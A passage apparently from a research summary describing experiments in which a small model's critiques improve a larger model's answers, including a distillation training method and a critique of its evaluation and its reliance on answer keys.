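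The first experiments involved no training. On a set of 60 competition problems, comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40% of them itself, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. Comments from Phi-4-mini raised Phi-4's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% on following precise instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions.

Some of the gain in following instructions probably came from the chance to revise rather than from the advice. The comparison model, which wrote fresh answers without revising them, met the instructions at least once in 16 attempts on 77.8% of tasks. With revision based on the weak model's comments, the figure was 90.8%, and it was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately chose comments that had previously made an answer worse. But on the science questions, the bad comments removed the benefit entirely.

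The training method, on-policy critique distillation, aims to make the improvement last when no critic is present:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model comments on each.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the comment.
3. The researchers keep the comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
4. They train the strong model, without the comment, to assign the same probabilities to each next token as it does with the comment.
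5. They repeat the process with new answers from the updated model, so that the comments address its current mistakes.

Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, with a pair of smaller models, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training, then fell to 39.3%. The test had only 121 questions, so the peak gain was about five more correct answers, and the researchers chose the peak using those same questions. The science result is therefore weak evidence of a lasting improvement.

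Jin and colleagues present the method as suited to tasks where reliable labels are unavailable, but the third step checks the revised answer against an answer key, so the weak model doesn't have to judge it. On a task without a key, the developer would need another way to choose which comments to keep. If the weak model made that choice, the strong model would again learn from errors that the weak model had failed to notice.
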